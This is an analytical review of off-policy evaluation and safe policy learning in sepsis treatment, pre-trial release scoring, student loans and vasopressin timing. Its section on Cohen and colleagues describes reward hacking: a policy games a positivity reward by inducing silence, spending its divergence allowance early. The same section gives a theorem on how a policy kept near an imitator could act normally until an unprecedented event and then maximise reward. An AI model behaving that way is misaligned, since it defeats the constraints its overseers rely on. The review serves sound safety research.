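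Even with a limit on each decision, divergence can add up over a stay. Patients in R-LLMC's test set had an average of 9.6 decisions, so a divergence of up to 1.2 per decision at $N=8$ allows about 11.5 for the stay. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, importance sampling would then need about $e^{11.5}$, or 100,000, records. At $N=4$ the total is at most 6.1 and importance sampling would need about 440 records, fewer than the 500 patients in the test set. Fitted Q-evaluation also gave almost identical values for the two versions, 0.687 at $N=4$ and 0.685 at $N=8$, so four candidates looks like the better choice, although Pei and colleagues kept eight.

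### An estimate that rests on about two patients

Pei and colleagues trained the system on 4,043 patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston database, and tested it on 500 others. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, discounted by 1% per interval, so every policy's value lies between −1 and 1. Their main estimate is doubly robust, with fitted Q-evaluation as its model. They limit the ratio for each decision to between 1/20 and 20.

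| Policy | Doubly robust (95% interval) | Fitted Q-evaluation | Effective sample | Steps at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model of clinicians | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 | 500 | 0% |
| Random | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| Language model without clinical training | 0.181 (−0.281 to 1.013) | 0.308 | 2.1 | 88.9% |
| Numerical imitator alone | −0.481 (−0.819 to 0.896) | 0.583 | 2.5 | 0.2% |
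| R-LLMC, eight candidates | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 | 1.9 | 47.1% |
| Value model choosing freely | 0.931 (0.847 to 1.057) | 0.684 | 1.1 | 91.8% |

R-LLMC's estimated gain over the clinicians is 0.214, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. If stays keep their average length, this gain corresponds to a fall in mortality of nearly 12 percentage points. Since 15.2% of the test patients died, the policy would have to prevent about three quarters of the deaths, which is as hard to believe as the AI Clinician's estimate. The version with four candidates scored 0.977, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to shrink from 9.6 decisions to about three.

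Some of the estimates are impossible. Without the disagreement filter, R-LLMC scored 1.022, and a version of the value model that spread its choices over all 25 treatments scored 1.136. The random policy scored −1.498, which is lower than the score if every patient died. Fitted Q-evaluation gave that policy 0.395, so the weighted correction must have subtracted about 1.9. By the end of the stay, a single patient had 99% of the weight, so the estimate mostly reflects the model's errors along that patient's stay, and those errors need not cancel.

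The filter lowered R-LLMC's score from 1.022, which is outside the possible range, to 0.881, which is inside it. Pei and colleagues describe this as a stabilising effect. But the effective sample size was still 1.9, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the weight, so the filtered estimate deserves little more trust than the unfiltered one.

The narrow interval provides little reassurance because Pei and colleagues held the fitted models fixed when they resampled the patients, and every resample contained the same number of deaths. For the clinicians, whose outcomes need no reweighting, ordinary sampling error would give an interval about two and a half times as wide as the reported one. For R-LLMC, the bootstrap is also unreliable because the weight is concentrated on so few patients.

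Fitted Q-evaluation also gives R-LLMC the higher value, by 0.118. This is better evidence, although the method relies on extrapolation. It estimated the clinicians' value at 0.567, below the roughly 0.64 implied by their mortality and average length of stay. The doubly robust estimate starts from the same predictions, so agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it appears.

Pei and colleagues justify drawing candidates by comparing how often the ratios hit the cap. The ratios were capped at 47% to 48% of steps for the best-of-eight policies, including those with a numerical proposal, and at 91.8% when the value model chose freely. If the model of the clinicians is accurate, the ratios average 1, so no more than 5% of them can exceed 20. Most of the capped ratios must therefore be at the lower limit, where the clinician gave a treatment that the policy would choose less than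 a twentieth as often as clinicians do. The lower rate of capping for the best-of-eight policies shows that drawing candidates kept them closer to practice.

Limiting the number of candidates did not make it possible to evaluate the policy by weighting. The random policy hit the cap at under 1% of steps and still had an effective sample size of 1.0, so the share of capped steps is a poor guide to overlap across a whole stay. Removing the cap changed R-LLMC's estimate only from 0.881 to 0.877, which shows that the cap wasn't producing the gain, but the estimate still rests on too few patients.

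The gain did not come from the language model either. A numerical network trained to imitate the same clinicians also scored 0.583 on fitted Q-evaluation before selection, and 0.711 with eight candidates and the filter. Pei and colleagues accept this and describe the language model's contribution as a more readable interface.

### The second hospital

The researchers left the language model unchanged and refitted the value model and the evaluation models on data from Peking University Third Hospital, where 34% of the 571 patients died. The estimated gain there was 0.058, with an interval of −0.043 to 0.172.

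The smaller gain is not simply a failed replication, because they changed the task as well. The policy chose only among five vasopressor levels, and they mixed every policy with a fitted model of the local clinicians:

$$\pi_{\text{site}}=\mu+\lambda\,(q-\mu),$$

where $q$ is the original policy. They reduced $\lambda$ until no ratio exceeded 20 or fell below 1/20, and until the validation data kept an effective sample of at least 10% at every step, with no patient holding more than 10% of the weight. This limits distance from the clinicians' fitted behaviour directly, much as Thomas and colleagues did by mixing old and new policies.

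The mixing made the estimates far less erratic, but it also diluted the policies. Even the random policy scored the same as the clinicians, at 0.330. Imitation alone gained an estimated 0.033, so choosing among eight candidates added only about 0.025. With the numerical imitator, selection added 0.010 by the doubly robust estimate but lowered the fitted Q-evaluation score by 0.024. The second hospital's data are therefore weak evidence that the value model improves treatment.

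### Close to the imitator or close to the clinicians

The bound on divergence measures distance from the proposal, which is only an estimate of what clinicians do. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their controls shows how much it matters. The numerical imitator had the same design as the network they used as the clinicians' behaviour policy, and was trained on the same records from a different random starting point. Even with no value model involved, the imitator's effective sample size was only 2.5 out of 500.

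Small differences at each decision are enough to shrink the effective sample this much over a stay. A mean squared weight of 1.7 per decision, compounded over 9.6 decisions, would reduce 500 patients to an effective sample of about three. The researchers created part of the difference deliberately by sharpening the imitator's probabilities so that it favoured common treatments more strongly. The clinicians' own effective sample of 500 is not reassuring, because it comes from comparing the fitted model with itself.

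Earlier sepsis research suggests that the errors are largest for the most severely ill patients. Raghu and colleagues compared several models of clinicians' behaviour with the treatments given to physiologically similar patients. A neural network put 21% of its probability on the wrong treatments for the least ill patients and 43% for the most severely ill. A simpler method based on similar patients did better, at 13% and 20%. R-LLMC's estimated gain was largest in the fifth of patients at highest risk, for whom its model of practice is probably least reliable.

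Choosing by value can also magnify an imitator's mistakes. Suppose clinicians give a treatment to one patient in 1,000, but the imitator assigns it a probability of 5% and the value model ranks it first. With eight candidates, the system chooses it 34% of the time. The divergence from the imitator stays within the bound, but the record of a patient who received the treatment has a weight of about 340, because the system chooses it about 340 times as often as clinicians do.

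### "Don't do anything I wouldn't do"

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give a general form of this objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They consider a trusted policy, an imitator trained on it, and a new policy that must stay close to the imitator. Kullback–Leibler divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the trusted and new policies can both be very close to the imitator while the new one is infinitely far from the trusted one. Training penalises an imitator heavily for missing what clinicians do, but hardly at all for putting a little probability on treatments they never give. Spreading 1% of its probability over such treatments adds only 0.01 to its training loss. If the new policy uses them even occasionally, its divergence from clinicians' practice is infinite.

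Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the trusted behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. Any explanation can be altered so that the person behaves normally until some unprecedented event and then pursues the highest reward. Records made before the event fit both versions equally well. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the altered version is only slightly more complex, so the imitator must keep giving it some probability. A new policy can then switch to near-maximal reward with only a small, one-off increase in divergence. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

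No real system reasons like this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a policy to play a teacher talking with a student, rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive, and limited its total divergence from the language model Mixtral. An empty reply counted as neutral, and the policy learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. It used most of its divergence allowance early to start the silence, after which more silence was likely under Mixtral too. An automated judge rated the original model's conversations better at least about 85% of the time. When the episodes were longer and the total allowance stayed the same, silence was at least as common, so the researchers advise limiting total divergence instead of divergence per step.

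R-LLMC is less exposed to this failure because it cannot carry unused allowance forward to make one large departure, and because its proposals depend on the patient's current measurements, not on a transcript of its own earlier choices. But the triangle inequality argument still applies to it in full.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the trusted policy. In sepsis, if two models put a treatment at 5% and a third at 0.1%, the system would use 0.1%. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the trusted policy is among the plausible models, any limit on distance from this imitator also limits distance from the trusted policy. R-LLMC's filter checks for disagreement about a treatment's value, not about how often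 clinicians give it. The cautious imitator is so far only a theoretical design. Cohen and colleagues think several models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend that where mistakes could be catastrophic.

In a LessWrong discussion also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the approach works only until someone wants an AI system to do what people cannot, and that a person might gladly reward a cure for malaria reached by steps they would never have taken. Another replied that anyone who can generalise from past rewards to a new situation can probably generalise from past behaviour too. The objection matters less for sepsis, because the system chooses among familiar doses and no one could use old records to verify an unfamiliar treatment anyway.

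Another suggestion in that discussion was to check that behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single steps to a summary of the whole. An example in Pei and colleagues' paper shows why this could be useful. Twelve intervals into a stay, R-LLMC recommends continuing fluid at the highest level, although the patient has stable blood pressure and normal lactate again, and has already received a lot of fluid. In the mock review, the reviewer cuts the dose from level 4 to level 1. A limit on each decision can miss this kind of error, because a large dose may be common enough to be allowed in any one interval even when the total over the stay is far more than clinicians would give.

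## Pre-trial release: changing a rule that left no overlap

In the hospital studies, doctors sometimes treated similar patients differently, so analysts could compare the treatments. Many public decisions don't vary in this way because officials follow a fixed rule, such as an income limit for a benefit. The behaviour policy then gives every action a probability of 0 or 1, so a new policy has no support wherever it departs from the old rule.

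One advantage of these records is that the analyst knows everything that went into the rule, so confounding, a serious worry in the arthritis and diuretics studies, does not arise. The whole difficulty is extrapolation. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) examines such a case, the risk scores that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, receive when deciding whom to release before trial.

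### The scores and the experiment

After an arrest, the judge can release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or demand cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age, current charges and criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A fixed table turns these into a recommendation, which is cash bail if the flag is raised or either score is 5 or 6.

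The flag comes from adding up points:

- 2 for a current violent offence, or 3 if the person is 20 or younger
- 1 for a charge already pending
- 1 for any earlier conviction
- 1 for one or two earlier violent convictions, or 2 for three or more

A defendant who scores four points is flagged. For example, a 19-year-old arrested for a violent offence with another charge pending is flagged, but a 21-year-old with the same charges is not.

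The data come from a randomised experiment with a single judge. The court calculated the scores in every case but showed them to the judge in about half, 948 of 1,891. New violent offences followed in 109 cases, according to an early draft of *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021). The experiment randomised whether the judge saw the report but didn't randomise its contents. The data therefore show what happens when the judge sees a flag for someone with five points, but not what happens when the judge sees a report on that person without a flag.

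### From a gap in the records to a worst case

Importance weights are useless here because the formula gives 0/0 for any changed decision. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* shows that if an analyst counts these terms as zero, the old rule scores best whenever a good outcome adds more utility than an action takes away, because every change loses recorded successes and gains nothing.

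Ben-Michael and colleagues start by splitting the value. Write $\mu(x)$ for the action that the old rule takes in situation $x$ and $\pi(x)$ for the new policy's action. Then

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)=\mu(x)\}\,r\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1\{\pi(x)\ne\mu(x)\}\,\bar r(x,\pi(x))\big].$$

The records determine the first term, which covers the people for whom the two policies agree. They say nothing directly about the second.

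The next step is to assume that average outcomes change only gradually with the score. Under a given action $a$, a difference of one point can change the average outcome by at most $\lambda_a$ (a *Lipschitz* condition). Each score at which the old rule did take action $a$ then limits how bad the outcome can be at the others:

$$\bar r(x,a)\ \ge\ L(x,a)=\max_{x':\,\mu(x')=a}\big\{\bar r(x',a)-\lambda_a|x-x'|\big\}.$$

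Economists call this *partial identification* because the data and the assumption give a range instead of a single number. The method then replaces the unknown outcomes with $L$ and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value $V_{\min}$.

The old rule has no unknown part, so its worst case is its actual value. If the old rule is among the candidates and the $\lambda_a$ are large enough, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

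$$V(\mu)=V_{\min}(\mu)\ \le\ V_{\min}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ V(\hat\pi),$$

so it cannot be worse than the old rule. This is pessimism again, except that the uncertainty from extrapolation stays the same however large the log becomes.

### A worked example with one cut-off

Suppose a court scores defendants from 0 to 9, with equal numbers at each score, and sends reminders to those who score 6 or more. The share who appear in court is as follows.

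| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reminder | 90% | 88% | 84% | 80% | 76% | 70% | | | | |
| With a reminder | | | | | | | 85% | 83% | 80% | 78% |

Attendance with reminders is 85% at score 6. If a one-point change in score changes that rate by at most 3 percentage points, attendance with reminders is at least 82% at score 5 and 79% at score 4. Both lower bounds exceed the attendance recorded at those scores without reminders. At score 3, the lower bound is 76%, below the recorded 80%, so these bounds support lowering the cut-off to 4 but no further.

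| Assumption about attendance with reminders | Lower bound at 5 | At 4 | At 3 | New cut-off | Guaranteed gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes by at most 3 points per step | 82% | 79% | 76% | 4 | 1.5 points |
| At most 8 points per step | 77% | 69% | 61% | 5 | 0.7 points |
| At most 20 points per step | 65% | 45% | 25% | 6 (no change) | 0 |
| Never lower at a lower score | 85% | 85% | 85% | 2 | 3.0 points |

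Three points is the smallest limit that fits the data, because attendance with reminders falls by that much between scores 7 and 8. With any limit above 15 points, the court keeps its old rule. The last row is based on a different kind of assumption, that lower-risk people do at least as well with a reminder as higher-risk people. This assumption permits the largest change.

Sampling error is a second reason for caution. If the 85% estimate had a lower confidence limit of 80%, the 3-point assumption would justify a cut-off of 5 instead of 4. More records would narrow the confidence interval, but the court would still have to choose which limit to use.

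The worst-case rule is also a choice, and a conservative one. With a limit of 8 points, attendance at score 4 with reminders could be anywhere from 69% to 100%, compared with 76% without them. Sending reminders therefore risks a loss of 7 points and might gain 24. A court that wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would send them, but one following the worst-case rule would not. In a similar example in the 2021 draft, the method moved a cut-off from 10 to 4 and improved the average outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible rule. The method was given the true smoothness limits, which nobody would have in practice.

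In a simulation in the *Supplemental Appendix*, fitting a curve and trusting it beyond the observed scores produced policies much worse than the old rule, while the worst-case method improved on the old rule on average at every setting. The comparison is a little unfair, since the curve had five parameters for five observed scores, and such curves tend to swing widely outside their data. Still, an analyst could not have told from the records which curves to avoid.

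### What the method changed in Dane County

Half the cases in the experiment had no report, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could put limits on how the *effect* of showing a report varies with the points, instead of on how offending varies. Effects often vary less than outcomes.

They assigned a loss of 1 to each flag and a loss of $u$ to each new violent offence. Removing a flag therefore reduces the expected loss if it raises the chance of a violent offence by less than $1/u$. They reported results for a range of values of $u$ rather than choosing one.

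| Part of the system | Assumption | Result at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flag: cut-off | Effects change gradually with points | Raised from 4 to at least 6 for $u$ up to 7; at higher costs the result depends on the smoothness limit |
| Flag: points | Each risk factor adds a fixed amount to the effect | Less weight on violent offences and convictions; original rule from $u=14$ |
| Flag: points | Pairs of risk factors may interact | No change for $u$ above 1 |
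| Flag: points, with the cost placed on cash bail | Either of the two above | No change |
| Missed-court and new-crime scores | Fixed amounts | No change for costs above 2 |
| Signature bond or cash bail | Fixed amounts | Essentially no change unless $u$ is low |

Raising the cut-off to 6 would remove 95% of the flags. The reason for raising it is the report's effect at each score. For people with four points, the report had little effect on the judge's bail decision. For those with five, it raised the use of cash bail by more than 30 percentage points, with no meaningful fall in violent offending. Violent offences fell only among people with six points, the highest total in the data.

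Ben-Michael and colleagues set the smoothness limits from the data by multiplying the largest change in the estimated effect between neighbouring point totals by a safety factor. The largest change was 1.6 percentage points for reports without a flag and 43.3 for reports with one. When $u$ was 7 or less, the learned policy used the higher cut-off even with a safety factor of 10. With a factor of 3, it reverted to the old cut-off once $u$ reached 13.

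But part of this robustness comes from the costs. At $u=7$, a flag is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one violent offence for every seven people flagged. In the whole experiment, only about one case in 17 led to a violent offence. People with more points presumably offend more often, but the requirement is still demanding. At $u=1$, the version that changes the points never raises the flag.

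The fixed-amounts assumption, that each factor adds a set amount to the risk, is another way to fill the gap. Suppose a rule flags only people who have both a pending charge and an earlier conviction. Among unflagged people, 4% of those with neither go on to offend, 6% of those with only the charge and 7% of those with only the conviction. Under the assumption, $6+7-4=9\%$ of people with both would offend if left unflagged. The records can't test this, because nobody with both was ever left unflagged.

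Ben-Michael and colleagues could test for interactions among combinations that did occur. They found no sign of interactions among unflagged people ($p=0.75$) but some among flagged people ($p=0.067$). They warn against reading too much into the new points, and allowing pairs to interact removes nearly every recommended change.

The other scores were harder to improve because they have six levels each. To estimate even an additive effect, an analyst needs data on every level at every value of every risk factor, and the rule doesn't produce those combinations. For the bail recommendation, the additive model does make up for the missing combinations for some people with middling scores. But only three people with a new-crime score of 3 had been recommended for cash bail, far too few to support a change.

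### Bounding one policy, and borrowing from other groups

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use the same kind of smoothness assumption to estimate the value of a given policy instead of choosing a new one. They estimate the part with overlap by weighting and add upper and lower bounds for the rest. They prove that their bounds approach the tightest the assumption allows as the data grow.

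They tried this on records from Yahoo's front page, which had shown news articles at random. They discarded records to imitate a site that never showed less promising articles to users unlikely to click. Then they estimated a less restrictive policy's click rate and compared the estimate with the full random data. A fitted model on its own overestimated the click rate. The bounds widened as the policy moved further from the imitated practice, as they should. When 16.8% of records lacked overlap, a moderate smoothness limit made the interval 73.5% narrower than the one obtained by assuming only that click rates lie between 0 and 1.

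In another test, the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues gave intervals 40% to 50% wider, because its confidence band must hold at every score at once. Khan and colleagues call this needlessly loose for evaluation, which is fair, but a method that searches for the best-looking policy needs protection against choosing one that looks good by chance. Khan and colleagues' own intervals leave out sampling error, which can be large. With five characteristics per person, halving the worst-case error in the estimated bounds takes about 128 times as many records.

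Some fixed rules are a better starting point because their cut-offs differ between places. Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2022), in *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, studied student loans in Colombia, where each department (region) had its own test-score cut-off. A student just below the cut-off in one department could have the same score as an eligible student in another.

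Suppose department A requires 600 points for the loan and department B requires 700. Among students with 700 points, who are eligible in both departments, 80% enrol in higher education in A and 84% in B, a gap of 4 percentage points. At 650 points, 78% of eligible students in A enrol. If the gap changes by at most 2 percentage points between 700 and 650, then between 80% and 84% of B's students with 650 points would enrol if they were eligible. If 75% of them now enrol without the loan, extending it to them would raise their enrolment rate by at least 5 percentage points.

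This assumption is easier to accept than one about enrolment itself, because it allows departments to differ and the difference to change with the score, as long as it changes slowly. In a version from November 2026 with 11,635 applicants from 23 departments, the method raised estimated enrolment from 79.4% to at least 80.1%, about 82 more students, by making 289 more applicants eligible. With the total number of eligible applicants held fixed, the gain was about 34 students. The 80.1% figure is the worst case over differences between departments. It does not include sampling error, and searching for the best cut-offs makes the estimate somewhat optimistic.

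### Can anyone justify the extrapolation?

One objection is that nobody can check the smoothness assumption in cases with no records, which is where it matters. Data can show that a smoothness limit is too strict, but not that it is loose enough, because outcomes may change faster in those cases. Khan and colleagues accept this and write that choosing a value above the minimum "requires a subjective judgement about the structure of the problem".

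Even the check that is possible can fail in small samples. In one test, the fitted model stayed within a certain limit in every trial with up to 4,000 records, but in only 11% of trials with 10,000. The Dane County experiment had 1,891 records.

The case for a higher cut-off depends on the smoothness limit for reports without a flag. The method estimates that limit from people with zero to three points and applies it to people with four and five. Among flagged people, the effect jumped by 43 percentage points between scores of five and six. Some of that jump may be chance, since few people had six points, but it is a reason to doubt that effects stay smooth at the top of the scale. The 80% confidence level allows for sampling error but assumes the smoothness limit is correct, so it does not cover this doubt.

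Defenders of the method can reply that its assumption is at least an explicit number that others can dispute. In the sepsis studies, fitted Q-evaluation also extrapolated, but without showing where. Khan and colleagues advise against settling on one limit. They recommend that the user decide what a policy must achieve and then find the loosest assumption that still guarantees it. In the reminder example, the user would ask whether attendance could plausibly change by more than 15 points in one step, a question on which court staff may well have a view.

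The other reply is that a court that refuses to extrapolate will keep its rule indefinitely, because a fixed rule never produces the records that could show it to be wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method strongly favours the old rule, and they stress that a lack of evidence for change does not make the old rule a good one.

These replies justify calculating the bounds, but they less convincingly justify calling the result "safe", which depends on a limit that nobody has verified. The bounds may be most useful for deciding where to experiment. Zhang and colleagues mention *tie-breaker* designs, which apply a rule to the clear cases and randomise those near the cut-off. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that randomising a system's output can be impossible for ethical or practical reasons. But Dane County had already randomised whether the judge saw the report at all,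 so leaving the flag off at random for people with four or five points does not seem a much larger step.

### Whose harm counts

The guarantee covers only the outcomes and costs included in the calculation. Ben-Michael and colleagues say it does not show whether people with other priorities will be better off. They leave the choice of $u$ to policymakers and the communities affected.

A survey by Stevenson and Mayson offers a benchmark. Half the respondents rated being the victim of an assault as equivalent to between five days and six months in jail, which makes an assault between one sixth and 6 times as bad as a month of detention. Every value in that range would change the flag, but a flag doesn't always lead to a month in jail. If three flags in ten lead to an extra demand for cash bail, and each of those demands leads to a month in jail, the range for $u$ becomes roughly 0.6 to 20.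 The upper end is well into the region where the method keeps the old rule.

Jail, rather than the flag, harms the person arrested, who is legally presumed innocent and may lose a job or a home. When Ben-Michael and colleagues counted the harm as coming from the judge's bail decision instead of the flag, they found no change to the rule they could make with any statistical confidence. The recommendation to flag fewer people therefore depends on treating the flag itself as the harm.

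An average gain can also hide losses in some regions. When Zhang and colleagues held the total number of eligible students fixed, their method reduced the number in eleven departments and increased it in eight. Some of the largest cuts fell on Sucre and Putumayo, where higher education reached 17% and 12% of young people, and some of the largest gains went to Santander and Quindío, where it reached about half. The pattern had exceptions, but a rule that maximises total enrolment will tend to favour departments where a loan is more likely to lead to a college place. Zhang and colleagues leave guarantees for particular groups to later research.

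The choice of baseline also favours some people over others. When $u$ is high, the method keeps flagging people because the data can't rule out that the flags prevent violence, so the uncertainty counts against those arrested. The experiment also recorded what happened when the judge saw no report, so the value of that policy is known. A county that considers needless detention the greater harm could require any flag to do better than no report.

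## Vasopressin in septic shock: a recommendation far from practice, and later trials

Dane County's fixed rule left no variation to learn from, but doctors vary widely in how they treat septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Researchers can therefore recommend treatment that differs greatly from average practice and still find patients who received it.

Doctors treating septic shock first raise blood pressure with norepinephrine. If that isn't enough, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin, a hormone that also narrows the blood vessels, but they don't give an evidence-based point at which to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start it. The learned rule would start vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors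 had started it in 31%.

### The case for a large departure

Kalimouttou and colleagues learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients in three outside datasets covering 227 hospitals. They divided each stay into hours, up to 120, and the only choice each hour was whether to start vasopressin. The table compares the rule with what doctors did in the outside datasets. Interquartile ranges are in brackets.

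| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 (1 to 14) | 4 (1 to 8) |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.69) | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.45) |
| Organ failure score, from 0 to 24 | 9 (6 to 12) | 7 (5 to 10) |

The safety argument for staying close to current practice depends on that practice being a tolerable fallback, but vasopressin use varies so much that current practice is hard to define. Doctors gave vasopressin to 20% of patients in one outside dataset and 48% in another. They typically started it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14 in the California hospitals and 0.6 in a Pennsylvania hospital group. Nobody chose the average of these habits, so a rule that departs from it doesn't necessarily go against anyone's considered judgement.

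The randomised VASST trial also hinted at a benefit from vasopressin. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports that 35.4% of patients who received vasopressin as well as norepinephrine died within 28 days, compared with 39.3% on norepinephrine alone. Chance could explain that difference. But vasopressin seemed to help patients who were on no more than 15 µg of norepinephrine a minute. For someone weighing 80 kg, that is about 0.19 µg/kg/min, close to the median dose at which the OVISS rule would start vasopressin. The evidence that these patients responded differently from the others was weak ($p=0.10$).

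A policy that stayed close to practice hour by hour could also withhold vasopressin from nearly all of the 31% of patients who now receive it. In any given hour, doctors rarely start the drug, so a policy of always taking their most common action, as in the arthritis study, would agree with them in the great majority of hours while almost never starting it.

Finally, a large departure from practice might save many more lives than a small one. In the outside datasets, 41% of patients died in hospital. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an odds ratio for death of 0.81 when care matched the rule. If following the rule for a whole stay had that effect, mortality would fall to about 36%, or one fewer death for every 20 patients.

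### How many patients matched the rule

The researchers had reason to hope for adequate overlap. There are only two actions, whereas the AI Clinician had 25, and no decision remains once a patient is on vasopressin. Hospitals also differed so much in when they started the drug that an early start might be unusual in one and ordinary in another. This variation is less useful than variation among doctors at the same hospital, because hospitals also differ in their staff and patients.

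Most of this advantage disappears when the timing must match exactly. The rule recommended vasopressin at some point for 2,362 of the patients who received it, but only 338 of them (14%) received it in the recommended hour. If these counts refer to the outside datasets, about 6,500 more patients were recommended the drug but never received it, and about 500 were neither recommended it nor given it, so roughly 850 of the 10,217 stays matched the rule from beginning to end.

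Each of the 338 patients would have to represent about 26 of the 8,884 whom the rule would treat. If the weights were equal within each group of matching patients, the effective sample size would be about 440. The true figure is probably lower, because doctors seldom start vasopressin in milder cases, and the patients in those cases who receive it when the rule recommends it get especially large weights. Even 440 is only 4% of the patients, less than half the minimum in the diuretics study, but it is far more than the 25 matching patients in the earlier sepsis analysis.

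These calculations are rough because the article reports neither an effective sample size nor the distribution of the weights. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an independent appraisal, adds that the researchers capped extreme weights in their analysis of deaths without saying how many they capped, and gave no figures for the accuracy of their model of doctors' decisions. It also criticises the learning method, fitted Q-iteration, which had no penalty for choosing actions that nobody had taken in a similar state. BCQ and CQL are designed to guard against such choices.

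Weighted importance sampling estimated that the rule outperformed the doctors by 31 points in the outside data, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. In the 628 California patients, the estimated difference was 15 points, with an interval of −48 to 129.

It is hard to say what 31 points means for a patient. According to The Bottom Line, a death subtracts 20 points and each recorded hour of survival adds 1. Over the next few hours, a lower organ failure score adds 3 points, while lower lactate (high lactate is a sign of poor circulation), adequate blood pressure and less norepinephrine add 1 each. Mortality was 41%, so avoiding the 20-point penalty in every patient who died would add only about 8 points on average. Yet Kalimouttou and colleagues report a difference of 29 for the mortality component alone, which is possible only if that component includes the hourly points or uses another scale.

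The Bottom Line calculates that, under the hourly points, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours earns as much from survival as one who dies there after 44. The other rewards favour vasopressin fairly directly. It raises blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so starting it earns points whether or not it helps anyone survive. The organ failure score also counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. This may partly explain why the rule recommends vasopressin for nearly everyone. Doctors also decide when to reduce norepinephrine, so the outcome measure may itself be confounded, as happened in a study of stroke prevention.

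### Comparing matched with unmatched care

The odds ratio avoids this difficulty because it is based on deaths. Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded whether the doctor followed the rule's recommendation in each hour, then compared the odds of death in hospital between matching and non-matching care. They weighted patients by the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatment they received, which makes the two groups alike in their measured characteristics. The odds ratio for matching care was 0.81, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.91. Matching care was also associated with lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (0.47), but not with any difference in the odds of needing a ventilator (1.00).

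The comparison improves on the U-curve check, which made no such adjustment. It estimates the effect of matching the rule if the measurements capture everything that influenced both the timing of the drug and survival, and if there is enough overlap. Otherwise it also reflects differences between doctors who agree with the rule and those who don't.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose vasopressin has no effect on anyone, and half the patients are in units that watch them closely. In those units, care matches the rule 45% of the time and 32% of patients die. In the other units, care matches 15% of the time and 46% die. Pooling the units gives a mortality of 35.5% with matching care and 40.5% without, an odds ratio of 0.81. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may partly be a sign of vigilance.

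The OVISS analysis compared care that matched the rule with care that differed from it. Usual care includes both, but CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* describes the result as 19% lower odds of death than with usual care. In the same article, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

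Kalimouttou and colleagues made several checks for confounding. One was to calculate an *E-value*, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the association away. An odds ratio of 0.81 for a common outcome is roughly a risk ratio of $\sqrt{0.81}=0.90$, or 1.11 when inverted, and

$$E=1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times(1.11-1)}\approx1.46 .$$

A factor could therefore account for the whole result if it made matching care 46% more likely and changed the risk of death by the same ratio, beyond what the measured characteristics explain. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would move the upper end of the interval (0.91) to no effect. Unmeasured factors could plausibly be this strong in septic shock, because the data did not include where the infection was or when doctors removed its source.

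The table shows the other checks alongside the tests of the model's settings.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Adding characteristics of the hospital and unit (Pennsylvania data) | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock begins | 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30) |
| Whether death fell in an odd or an even hour | 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44) |
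| Discounting later rewards by 5% an hour instead of 1% | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour periods instead of one-hour periods | Not significant |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | Not significant |

Following the rule can't affect whether a death falls in an odd-numbered hour, so the test with odd and even hours should show no association. Kalimouttou and colleagues found no significant association, which is mildly reassuring. But the interval is wide enough to include a spurious association as large as the main result (1.23 in this direction).

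In the two-hour test, starting vasopressin early in everyone showed no advantage, so if the rule helps, it must be by choosing the right moment for each patient. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that outcomes worsened when doctors started earlier than the rule advised. The two-hour test supports this only weakly, because its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

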